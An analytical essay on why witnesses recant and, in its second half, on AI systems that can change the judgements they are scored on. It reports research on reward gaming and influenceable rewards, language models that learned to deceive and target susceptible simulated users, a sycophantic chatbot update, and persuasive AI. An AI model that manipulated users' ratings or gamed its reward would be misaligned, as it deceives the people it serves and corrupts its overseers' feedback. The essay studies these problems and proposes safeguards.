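A jail in Washington State records detainees' phone calls, and an automated message says so at the start of each call. For *Meet me at the hill where we used to park*, Bonomi, Gangamma and colleagues (2011) obtained recordings for 25 couples in which the man was held on a felony domestic violence charge. In 17 of the couples, the woman eventually said she would recant. The recordings for the other eight were unusable, mostly because the man was talking to someone else or the audio was unclear or incomplete. The recordings ran from 30 to 192 minutes per couple. The women's injuries included broken bones, and several had lost consciousness during strangulation.

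The calls went through five stages, although couples moved back and forth between them. At first the couple argued about what had happened, and the woman held to her account. In the second stage, the man played down the violence and described how much he was suffering in jail. One woman was threatening to tell the police about earlier attacks until the man talked of suicide and asked whether anyone loved him. She spent the remaining calls calming him and promising to help get him out. In the third stage, the couple talked about their memories and what life apart would be like. Next he asked her to recant, and she agreed. Finally, they worked out together what each would say.

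Bonomi and colleagues concluded that the appeals to sympathy influenced the women most. Only one of the 17 men made a direct threat. In Grabmeier's *Jailhouse phone calls reveal why domestic violence victims recant* (2011), Bonomi doubts that the men avoided threats because they were being recorded, and suggests they realised that a threat might make the woman hang up. But a man who knows the jail is recording him has an obvious reason not to threaten anyone, and a man who has already broken his partner's bones may not need to threaten her. The scarcity of direct threats in the calls therefore doesn't show that the women were unafraid. *How Abusers Coerce Recantation* lists other reasons for recanting that may never come up on the phone, such as dependence on the abuser's money or fear of deportation.

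The study also includes no couples in which the woman refused to recant. Men in those couples may have made the same appeals and failed, so the recordings show how some men persuaded women to recant, but not how often such appeals work.

By the end, some of the women were helping to revise their own accounts. One had accused the man of trying to drive her car off the road, but in a later call she suggested that he had only put his hand on the wheel and steered her back onto the road. Another man told the woman to say she had lied to the police because she thought he was cheating on her. In a written statement, either retraction could look like the woman's own change of mind, and the first woman could truthfully say that the new wording was hers.

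### Children who took back allegations

Children depend on the people around them even more than these women did. Malloy, Lyon and Quas (2007), in *Filial Dependency and Recantation of Child Sexual Abuse Allegations*, studied a random sample of 257 cases from Los Angeles County, involving children aged 2 to 17. Social workers had concluded in each case that the abuse happened and had taken the case to a court that can remove children from their parents. Excluding five cases in which the child never reported abuse, children recanted in 58, or 23.1%. On average, they first recanted in their fourth interview. Twenty-eight of the 58 children later reaffirmed at least part of the allegation.

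A child was more likely to recant if she was younger, if she had accused a parent or a parent's partner, or if the other caregiver, usually her mother, was unsupportive. The researchers counted a caregiver as unsupportive if, for example, she doubted the child, blamed her or stayed with the accused. Having an unsupportive caregiver multiplied the odds of recanting by about 2.5. If a child with a supportive mother had a 15% chance of recanting, an otherwise similar child with an unsupportive mother would have a 31% chance. The family factors left most of the variation unexplained, so they are a poor guide to whether any one child will recant.

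Caregivers also seem to affect whether children report abuse at all. *Caregiver Support and Child Sexual Abuse* describes a 1992 study of children who were diagnosed with a sexually transmitted disease when nobody had suspected abuse. When interviewed, 63% of those with supportive caregivers disclosed abuse, compared with 17% of those with unsupportive ones.

If the children who recanted were correcting false allegations, recantations should be rarer where other evidence supports the child. Malloy, Lyon and Quas found rates of 20% in cases with medical evidence and 17% in cases where the accused had at least partly admitted the abuse. These are slightly below the overall rate, but the differences were not statistically significant. The rate was also about 17% in cases with a custody dispute, where one might expect more false allegations.

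Other psychologists think truthful children seldom recant. London, Bruck and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the contemporary literature on how children report sexual abuse to others*, conclude that recantation is uncommon among valid cases that reach a forensic evaluation. A 1996 study of cases that social services had also substantiated found a rate of only 4%. It counted only recantations to police and social workers, but when Malloy, Lyon and Quas counted only those, their rate was still 16.9%. They suggest that the children in their study had more interviews over a longer period and less supportive families. Their figure therefore probably doesn't apply to abused children in general, but it is hard to attribute to false allegations.

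*Familial Influences on Recantation in Substantiated Child Sexual Abuse Cases* (Malloy, Mugno and colleagues, 2016) later compared the 58 recanters with 58 children from the same sample who had not recanted, matched on age, relationship to the accused and the caregiver's support. Of the children who had another relative say they disbelieved the allegation, 66% recanted, compared with 44% of the rest. Half the children compared were recanters by design, so only the differences between groups are informative.

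Recantation was also more common if someone at the first hearing had recommended visits between the child and the accused (63% against 44%). Actual visits did not predict recantation once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Social workers may have recommended visits in cases they already doubted, so this is weak evidence that seeing the accused caused children to recant.

Malloy, Mugno and colleagues describe an experiment that gives better evidence about cause, because the researchers knew what had happened. An adult broke a puppet in front of children aged 6 to 9 and asked them to keep it secret. The researchers had coached each child's mother to respond either supportively or unsupportively when the child told her. In a second interview, 46% of the children whose mothers had responded unsupportively took back their true report, while none of the children whose mothers had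 responded supportively did. Breaking a puppet is much less serious than abuse by a parent, so the percentages may not apply to abuse cases, but the experiment shows that a mother's reaction alone can make a truthful child recant.

The pressure is often indirect. *Recanting Children's Descriptions of Influences and Pressures to Recant* (Szojka, Wylie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 53 children who took back allegations of sexual abuse, nearly all against relatives. About half spoke of affection for the accused, and 55% mentioned being separated from their family or wanting to be reunited. About 38% described pressure from relatives, but only 11% said their mother had coached them and 4% mentioned pressure from the accused. A 12-year-old girl borrowed a friend's phone to call her grandfather, whom she had accused. He told her to say it was a lie, and she told her art teacher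 that it was. Another girl told her mother, then recanted a few days later because she "didn't want her suffering".

Removing a child from home may protect her from this kind of pressure, but it gives her another reason to recant. In the matched study, 46% of the children removed from home recanted, compared with 68% of those who stayed, although the difference was not significant in the full analysis. Szojka and colleagues suggest that removal helps when it separates a child from an unsupportive mother, and may backfire when the child is placed with unsupportive relatives or sees them often.

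### How much a recantation proves

How much a recantation should count against the original accusation depends on how often truthful accusers recant. Suppose that 90% of accusations are true and that half of false accusers eventually recant. If 23% of truthful accusers also recant, then:

P(true | recanted) = (0.9 × 0.23) / (0.9 × 0.23 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 81%

If only 4% of truthful accusers recant, the probability that the accusation is true falls to about 42%. Whether a court should still think the accusation is probably true can therefore depend on which of the two groups of psychologists is right.

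Evidence of pressure doesn't prove the accusation either. Szojka and colleagues point out that families also pressure children whose allegations are false. If pressure made children with true and false allegations equally likely to recant, the probability that the accusation is true would stay at 90%.

Some recantations are true, and people have left prison because of them. The National Registry of Exonerations collects American cases in which courts or officials have cleared someone after a conviction. Gross and Gross (2013), in *Witness Recantation Study*, found that 250 of the registry's first 1,068 cases involved a witness or victim who recanted after the conviction. The witness admitted to lying in 225 of these cases and to making a mistake in the other 25. Such recantations occurred in 67 of the 129 exonerations for child sexual abuse and 139 of the 486 for murder.

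In many of these cases, the original accusation was made under pressure. In murder cases, police and prosecutors had threatened witnesses or offered them secret deals. Official misconduct occurred in 73% of the murder exonerations with a recantation, compared with 51% of those without. About half of the child abuse cases with recantations came from the panics over satanic rituals and day-care centres in the 1980s and early 1990s, when social workers and other officials pressed children to make accusations. In the other child abuse cases, the accuser had sometimes lied out of anger, or a relative had encouraged the accusation, often during a divorce or custody battle.

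Because the registry includes only people who were cleared, Gross and Gross can't say what share of all recantations are true. A man whose accuser recants but isn't believed stays in prison and never enters their data.

Courts have long been suspicious of recantations. In 1916, New York's highest court called them the least reliable form of proof. A recanting witness usually admits to having lied before, and a convicted man's friends and relatives may have spent years trying to change the witness's mind. A new trial may be difficult by then, because other witnesses have died or forgotten what they saw. According to Szojka and colleagues, courts look for signs that the witness colluded with the defendant or was pressured by anyone else.

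These precautions are sensible, but they have kept innocent people in prison for years. In murder exonerations where other new evidence emerged before the witness recanted, 57% of defendants left prison within two years of the recantation. Where the recantation came first, only 8% did, and half waited eight years or more. Courts acted faster in the child abuse cases, where the accusation had usually been the main evidence that a crime had occurred.

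### Keeping the first statement

The traditional common-law rule let jurors use a witness's earlier statement as a reason to doubt her testimony, but not as proof of the facts in it. Getting her to recant could therefore end a case that depended on her word. In California v. Green (1970), a teenager had testified at a preliminary hearing that John Green supplied him with marijuana. At the trial, the teenager said he had been on LSD and couldn't remember. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows a court to use such an earlier statement as proof if the witness is at the trial and the defence can question him. Rules of evidence can be stricter than the Constitution. For example, the federal rule on inconsistent statements requires that the witness made the earlier statement under oath at a hearing or similar proceeding, so what a woman tells a police officer at her door doesn't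 qualify under that rule.

Canada's Supreme Court changed the traditional rule in R. v. B. (K.G.) (1993). Three young men had told the police on video that their friend admitted to a fatal stabbing, then said at his trial that they had lied. The trial judge didn't believe the recantations but had to acquit. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial and held that an earlier statement can count as proof if it is reliable enough. Ideally, the witness gives it under oath after a warning about lying, the police film the whole interview, and the defence can question the witness at trial. The judge must also be satisfied that investigators did not coerce the statement, which is important because so many of the murder exonerations involved official misconduct.

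Under either ruling, a woman who has sincerely changed her mind can't withdraw her first account. She can only add another, as survivors in Canada and Ireland could attach amendments to official records. She can explain the change, but jurors who watch a video of her in tears on the night of her partner's arrest may find it more convincing than her calm correction a year later, whichever is true. If her first account was under oath, admitting that it was false may also expose her to a perjury charge. This risk deters witnesses from lying for a partner, but it also deters them from correcting a lie that the police pressured them to tell.

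### When the witness stays away

If an accuser doesn't come to court, American prosecutors usually can't use her formal statement to the police, because the defendant has a right to confront her. He loses this right if he wrongfully caused her absence in order to stop her from testifying, a rule called forfeiture by wrongdoing. The U.S. Supreme Court required proof of that intention in Giles v. California (2008). Dwayne Giles had shot and killed his former girlfriend and claimed self-defence, and prosecutors used a statement she had made to the police about three weeks before her death, describing an earlier attack. The Court added that a history of abuse could be evidence that a defendant meant to stop a witness from testifying.

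The jail calls could prove such an intention, since some of the men told the women exactly what to do. But if a woman comes to court and tells the new story, she is available for questioning, so forfeiture doesn't apply. A plea for sympathy is also harder to prove wrongful than a threat, unless a court had already forbidden the man to contact her.

The rule is riskier for a woman who stays away because she has honestly reconsidered. A judge has to decide, usually on the balance of probabilities, whether her partner kept her from coming to court. If the judge mistakes a reconciliation for manipulation, jurors hear the statement she no longer stands by and may never learn that she changed her mind.

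### Prosecuting without her cooperation

Prosecutors can also build a case without the victim's testimony. The Boothbay Register's *Recanting in Domestic Abuse* lists photographs of injuries, medical records, emergency calls and eyewitness accounts among the evidence they can use. In Davis v. Washington (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use a recording of a woman's call for help during an emergency, even though she did not testify.

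If her cooperation can't decide the case, her partner has less reason to pressure her. The other two rules reduce that incentive less. However, this approach gives a sincere change of mind as little weight as a coerced one. Photographs of a bruise can't show who started a fight, yet the prosecution may go ahead even if the woman says she described the fight wrongly. She may also decide not to call the police next time, knowing that she can't stop a prosecution.

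Bonomi and colleagues recommend giving victims a trusted advocate from the start of the case. The women in their study resisted more when friends or relatives were with them during a call, although all 17 still agreed to recant. An advocate could warn a woman about the appeals she is likely to hear and leave the decision to her. This would interfere less with sincere changes of mind than the legal rules do, if the advocate has no interest of their own, such as helping the prosecution win.

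### What the recordings added

Bonomi and colleagues could tell how the recantations came about because they had a record of the contact between each accused man and the witness, with her first account, his arguments and her new account in order. They could not have learned this from the wording of her final statement, or from her sincerity, since some of the women seem to have come to believe parts of the new version.

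What a couple said to each other is much better evidence of whether a recantation was pressured than the fact that they talked. Suppose that 70 of 100 recantations result from pressure and 30 are sincere, and that the couple had talked in 95% of the pressured cases and 60% of the sincere ones. Knowing that they talked then raises the probability of pressure only from 70% to 79%. Suppose also that the man told the woman what to say in 60% of the pressured cases and 2% of the sincere ones. A recording of him doing so raises the probability from 70% to about 99%, and a complete record without such instructions lowers it to about 49%.

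Records of pressure on witnesses are seldom complete. MPR News' *Calls from jail shed light on intimate crime* (2011) describes a defendant who got a friend to promise to make calls for him. The jail's recordings exposed that plan, but not all such plans are made on a monitored phone. Pat Kittridge, a Minnesota public defender, objects that poorer defendants are less likely to post bail, so they stay where the jail monitors their calls. A defendant who can afford bail can go home and make the same appeals in person. Most of the pressure on children also happens at home, and a recanting child may deny it. Szojka and colleagues cite an 11-year-old who testified that nobody had pressured her, despite extensive evidence that her mother and aunt had questioned her sceptically.

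The same test should apply to the first account, since police and social workers can also be interested parties. A full recording of a witness's first interview would show whether an officer had threatened her or supplied the answers. Malloy, Lyon and Quas recommend recording children's early disclosures and asking children whether anyone has pressed them to keep quiet or recant.

Records of contact can expose the witness as well as the person influencing her. The jail recordings included the women's memories, money problems and declarations of love, and the researchers didn't need their consent because the calls were public records. Recording only what was said to the witness would reveal less about her. On the burns ward, where the pressure might come from the software itself, a log of every message the tablet displayed before the patient changed her 8 to a 5 would show whether she had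 seen what most patients enter, without anyone having to ask her why she changed it.

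## AI systems that can change the judgements they learn from

A log of the tablet's messages could show that the ward's software influenced a revision, but scoring the software on patients' reports would still create an incentive to influence revisions. The strength of that incentive depends on which version of a report counts toward the score.

Suppose the patient rates her hospital stay 4 out of 10, with 10 the best, on the day she goes home. Over the next month she has several conversations about it with the hospital's AI system, and then changes her rating to 7. If the hospital scores the system on her latest report, the system gains 3 points. If only her first report counts, the system gains nothing. If the hospital averages her reports, the system gains 1.5 points.

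Suppose also that the same effort could have improved another patient's stay by 2 points. A system scored on the latest report does better by talking to the first patient. If it is scored on the average or the first report, it does better by improving care, though with averaging this holds only if she revises once. If the system gets her to enter the 7 twice more, the average of her four reports is 6.25, a gain of 2.25, which is more than the 2 points from improving care. Counting only the first report avoids this problem, but if her 4 was hasty, her correction doesn't count. The system could also influence the first report, for example by asking for it just after a dose of painkiller.

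### How readily people accept an altered answer

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether 160 people they met in a park in Sweden would notice when an answer wasn't theirs. Each person rated 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The survey was on a clipboard, with a lightly glued slip of paper covering some of the statements on the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and uncovered new versions of the statements. The researchers then asked about two of these. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

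The researchers asked participants to read these answers aloud and explain them. Participants corrected only 47% of the reversals, even counting those they mentioned after the experiment. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants did better when they held strong opinions, but they still missed 31% of the reversals where they had chosen an end of the scale. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the first choice blindness experiment, which used photographs of faces, people failed to notice 87% of the switches at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

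Listening to people's reasons would not have exposed the switch. Three raters who did not know the original ratings read transcripts of the explanations and estimated each speaker's position. Their estimates for accepted reversals matched the altered position at least as well as their estimates for unaltered statements matched the true one. A nurse who asks the patient why she changed her rating to a 7 may therefore hear a sensible argument for the 7, whoever was responsible for the change.

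Asking people to explain an altered answer may even make the change last longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) ran one experiment with 140 people and another with 232, nearly all young adults. Participants answered political questions on a tablet, which secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to confirm the answers they saw, while the others also had to explain them. Participants in both experiments accepted about half of the altered answers.

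Participants answered the same questions again on paper a few minutes later. On questions where they had accepted a change, about 70% of their answers were on the new side of the scale. A week later, 41% still were in the first experiment and 47% in the second. On questions the tablet had not altered, only 12% and 17% of answers had switched sides by then. Participants who accepted a change and only confirmed it moved about 17 points further towards it on a 100-point scale than those who corrected theirs. Explaining the altered answer added roughly another 10 points.

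These figures exaggerate the effect of the trick, because people with weaker views were more likely to accept a change and might have moved more anyway. The tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so a fairer comparison includes the changes that people corrected. With those included, the average shift was 12 to 13 points after a few minutes and 5 to 7 points after a week.

One objection is that people in these experiments barely had opinions to begin with. *How to change the opinion on opinion change*, the researchers' report to their funder, argues that random answers would not have stayed changed for a week. The stability of the unaltered answers is better evidence against this objection, since people answering at random would have crossed the middle of the scale about half the time.

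People may know more about their own pain than about school policy, so these rates may not apply to reports of experience. However, psychologists have also changed what people believe happened to them. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, they falsely told 180 people that egg salad had made them ill in childhood. A significant minority came to believe it after first denying it.

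In all these experiments, the researchers lied to participants about their past. An optimizer that did the same would have to forge the patient's record, and a copy of the record outside its control would expose the forgery. But it wouldn't need to forge anything if an ordinary conversation could change the patient's mind.

### Good reasons to change a rating

A revision can also be an honest correction. Since giving the 4, the patient may have learned that the treatment she hated prevented an infection.

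Ratings made from memory can also differ from ratings made at the time. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy. For a random half, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what had come before. These patients rated their pain in the last moments at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 for the others. Despite the added discomfort, they later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant, at 4.4 compared with 4.9.

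The ratings given during the procedure are better evidence of how much it hurt, but the later judgement may matter more to someone deciding whether to have it again. In the trial, patients who had the longer procedure were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy, which could save their lives. But a system scored on remembered pain would have an incentive to add those three minutes even if patients gained nothing else from them, because doing so could improve their later ratings without the system saying anything to them.

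### Learning that a system can't steer

A designer might try to build a system that learns from reports but gains nothing by influencing them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties such a system could have, in a setting where an agent learns which reward function is right while already acting to score well on it.

The stronger property is being uninfluenceable. Let h be the complete history of what the agent did and observed, R a reward function, and μ one of the environments the agent might be in. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule assigning reward functions to environments such that:

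P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summing over every possible μ

In other words, facts about the world settle which reward function is right, and the agent's actions can only help it discover those facts.

The weaker property, unriggability, requires only that the agent can't push the result in a chosen direction on average. The reward function it expects to end up with must be the same whatever it plans to do.

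Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, but when the parents disagree, that choice decides the answer. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can get either answer by choosing which parent to ask.

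An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should earn a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the reward will be for a white win, so reversing the rule doesn't change the average. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

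Riggable processes are worse. The researchers simulated the career choice on a small grid, where every step reduced the reward by 0.1. When the agent could predict with certainty that both parents would say "doctor", it never asked them. Because it hadn't asked, the choice still counted as undecided, so it walked to the banker's money and credited itself with half of the reward of 10. It had actually earned nothing and lost 0.1 for the step, judged by the answer both parents would have given. An optimizer that predicts a low rating from an unhappy patient has a similar incentive not to ask her.

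The patient's right to revise is riggable if her revision depends on how the system talks to her. Suppose she has a 60% chance of changing her rating from 4 to 7 after a cheerful conversation and a 20% chance after a neutral one. Her expected final rating is then 5.8 if the system chooses the cheerful conversation and 4.6 if it chooses the neutral one.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write in the envelope itself. It gains nothing by doing this if it is told instead to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on. For the patient, this would mean scoring the system on the rating she would have settled on without it.

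The remedy requires designers to specify that imaginary situation precisely, in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. They don't prove this, and a revision that would have happened anyway does no harm. But the warning fits a right to revise, because the patient's power to correct the system also gives the system a way to change what it learns.

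### Which version of a person should count

Even if the system could predict every change of mind, its designers would still have to decide which judgement it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a state, θ, that can change over time. Each state has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another. A system influences a person if the likely course of θ differs from what it would have been had the system done nothing. The system has an incentive to influence her if every highest-scoring policy has this effect.

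They compare eight objectives, each of which answers the question of whose judgement counts differently.

| Objective | Judgement that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own, at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please later |
| Final reward | Her last one | Ignores everything she objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | Her first one | Can lock in old views and make her later self miserable |
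| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Can't count improvements on them, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her own at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her present one, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
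| ParetoUD | That of every version of her the system could bring about | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues test the objectives on invented cases. In one, a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first push counts as −100 because he still hates such material, and each later push counts as +100 because he now likes it. Under real-time reward, converting him is the best policy if the system plans at least three steps ahead. Under final reward, one step is enough because only Bob's preferences after conversion count. Scoring by the patient's latest report is much like final reward.

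Initial reward would protect Bob if he started out hating conspiracy theories. If he started out believing them, the system would keep him that way, and would pull him back if he later stopped believing them. Initial reward can also make people unhappy. Another invented character, Derek, wants to be a poet, so the system encourages him. He becomes a poet and hates it.

Stretching exercises after a burn can be painful, and a patient may at first think they aren't worth it, although in a year she would be glad to have done them. An AI system rewarded only according to her initial judgement won't encourage her to do them. One rewarded according to her final judgement will, but it may also persuade her to be content with poor care.

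Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow only influence that nobody could object to. It requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by the standards the person would hold in every state they could reach. It then rules out any policy that another acceptable policy improves on. The exercises would fail this test because her present self objects. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

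No formula can tell good influence from bad using the ratings alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence, with the same ratings, can seem desirable if the story behind it changes. Bob's ratings could equally be those of a man who hates exercise until a coach gets him started. Planning over a shorter period reduces a system's incentive to manipulate people slowly, but a system that ignores the future still has a strong incentive to show people clickbait that they will regret reading.

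### What AI systems have done

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for this incentive in language models. They trained models on approval from simulated users who wanted, for example, therapy-like conversations or help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to win approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Screening the training conversations with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

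The users were simulated, and the models are now old. But the result about the 2% matters for a right to revise, because an inspector who sampled a hundred conversations might find only two bad ones, or none.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings encouraged flattery, which OpenAI had not intended, and the new signal, together with other changes, had probably weakened the one that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in small trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

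Later models can also change people's minds by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first study, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, talked to a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than the human persuaders did.

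Most of the debaters then spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before each reply. Hackenburg and colleagues think its advantage came from the number of factual claims it could make, which was about 37 per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. People could hardly tell whether the claims were true, and how much they suspected the other side of lying was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

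A shift of 13 points out of 100 corresponds to 1.3 points on the patient's scale, so one average conversation wouldn't turn a 4 into a 7. The study was also about political opinions, and an AI system has fewer facts to offer someone about her own pain. But it can talk to her more than once, and it can tell her how other patients rated the same treatment, how much worse her stay could have been and what difficulties the staff faced.

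### How long the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

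Other changes have lasted longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and hadn't recovered two months later. The model argued against each person's own evidence, which may explain why the effect lasted. Many participants probably welcomed the change, so how long a judgement lasts doesn't show whether it is genuine or manipulated.

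### Waiting and independent advice

One safeguard is a cooling-off period, which delays a revision until the person has had time to reconsider. If the 7 came from a persuasive conversation whose effect has mostly faded, the patient may give a different number when the hospital asks again. The hospital should ask without showing her either rating, since people in the choice-blindness experiments tended to defend whatever answer they saw.

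Nobody knows how long the wait should be. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, the average effect of an altered answer fell by between 40% and 64% in a week, so a one-week wait would filter out only some of the influence. Ten months would filter out most of the political persuasion, but that is a long time to delay an honest correction. The system must also leave the subject alone during the wait, or it can renew the effect as it fades.

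To reduce the downside of waiting, the hospital could use the patient's new rating to guide her care immediately, but count it toward the system's score only if she gives a similar rating after the wait. This protects her right to correct her record without rewarding the system for a correction that won't last. The arrangement protects her less if acting on the new rating right away causes irreversible harm, for example if she refuses surgery that she needs now.

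An adviser independent of the system could help her sooner, much like the advocate Bonomi and colleagues propose for women under pressure to recant. The adviser could tell her what the system gains from a higher rating and which facts it left out. But the debaters' results suggest that the adviser shouldn't try to out-argue the system. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages reduced its advantage more than giving its opponents eight hours of coaching, though the slower AI still persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters.

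The adviser would also need to hear about her experience. If the adviser is another AI system that learns from users' approval, it has the same incentive to please her.

### Removing the reward and keeping both versions

The hospital could instead give the system no credit for revisions that the system influenced. To estimate this influence, the hospital might choose 100 of 1,000 patients at random and forbid the system to discuss their stay with them. Suppose every patient first gives a rating of 4. Later, 10% of the patients without conversations change their rating to 7, and 40% of the others do. The average rating rises by 0.3 points without conversations and by 1.2 points with them. The hospital credits the system with 0.3 points per patient and ignores the other 0.9.

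This method doesn't require asking anyone for her reasons, so it reveals less than investigating each revision would. If the conversations never stopped anyone from revising, about three in four of the people who revised after talking to the system did so because of it, but the method can't identify which people those were.

The rule has to exclude both credit and blame for changes the system causes in patients' ratings. If the system lost points when its conversations led patients to lower their ratings, it would have an incentive to hide a medical error from them. But with neither credit nor blame, it has no incentive to tell them about the error, or that a painful treatment prevented an infection, so someone else would have to require it to do so. The rule also removes the incentive to influence patients' judgements without forbidding such influence, so the system might still change them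 while pursuing another goal, such as shorter stays.

Keeping both versions would help expose manipulation, as with the patient's 8 and 5. It would also protect against an altered record, as long as the patient can see the original and the system can't edit it. In the choice-blindness experiments, people who corrected a false answer hardly moved towards it afterwards. An inspector could also compare the direction of revisions across the ward. If patients who haven't talked to the system raise and lower their ratings equally often, but 90% of those who have talked to it raise them, the conversations need investigation.

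Even with both versions on file, the system may have influenced the 4 as much as the 7, especially if it decided when to ask for the 4.

### When there is no untouched baseline

Several of these measures depend on knowing what people would have said without the system. The strongest objection is that nobody can know this once people have lived with the system for years, because it will have helped choose their treatment, their news and perhaps their friends. A woman who has used it since childhood has no first report from before it began to influence her. Asking what she would have written in the envelope if nobody had switched the system on is like asking what she would have thought if she had grown up in another country.

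The randomly chosen group has a similar problem, because its members share a ward with other patients and may hear the system's arguments from them. If this led 25% of the group to revise instead of 10%, the system would be credited with 0.75 points per patient instead of 0.3, mostly for influence spread by word of mouth.

Carroll and colleagues accept that a baseline of doing nothing is hard to define in practice. They reply that it is still useful for analysing what a system has an incentive to do, and that designers should be most cautious about influence where the baseline is hardest to define. This is sensible advice, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide how to score a rating.

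A more practical reply is to measure only how discussing a stay with the system changes what patients think of the stay. The hospital can compare patients who receive the same care from the same system, which discusses the stay with only some of them. It could assign whole wards to one group or the other to keep the system's arguments from spreading between the groups. This would work even if the system had influenced everyone's tastes for decades, because the hospital doesn't need to know what patients would think in a world without AI.

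The narrower comparison can't detect slow changes that affect both groups equally. If the system gradually led a whole society to expect less from hospitals, ratings would rise in every ward and the difference between wards would stay the same. Old reports could reveal that standards had changed, but standards also change for good reasons, and holding everyone to the old ones would be society-wide lock-in.

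Another response is to restrict how the system may influence people, without using a baseline. Rules could forbid it to lie about earlier answers, time its requests for ratings to raise its score, or bring up a past rating unless the patient does. Inspectors could use a log to check compliance with most of these rules, without estimating what anyone would otherwise have thought. Courts similarly ask whether anyone threatened a witness, rather than what she would have said had she never met the defendant. Such rules would miss any method of influence that nobody had thought to forbid, and optimising for a higher score could lead the system to use one. The rules would therefore work best alongside a scoring method that rewards the system as little as possible for influencing people.
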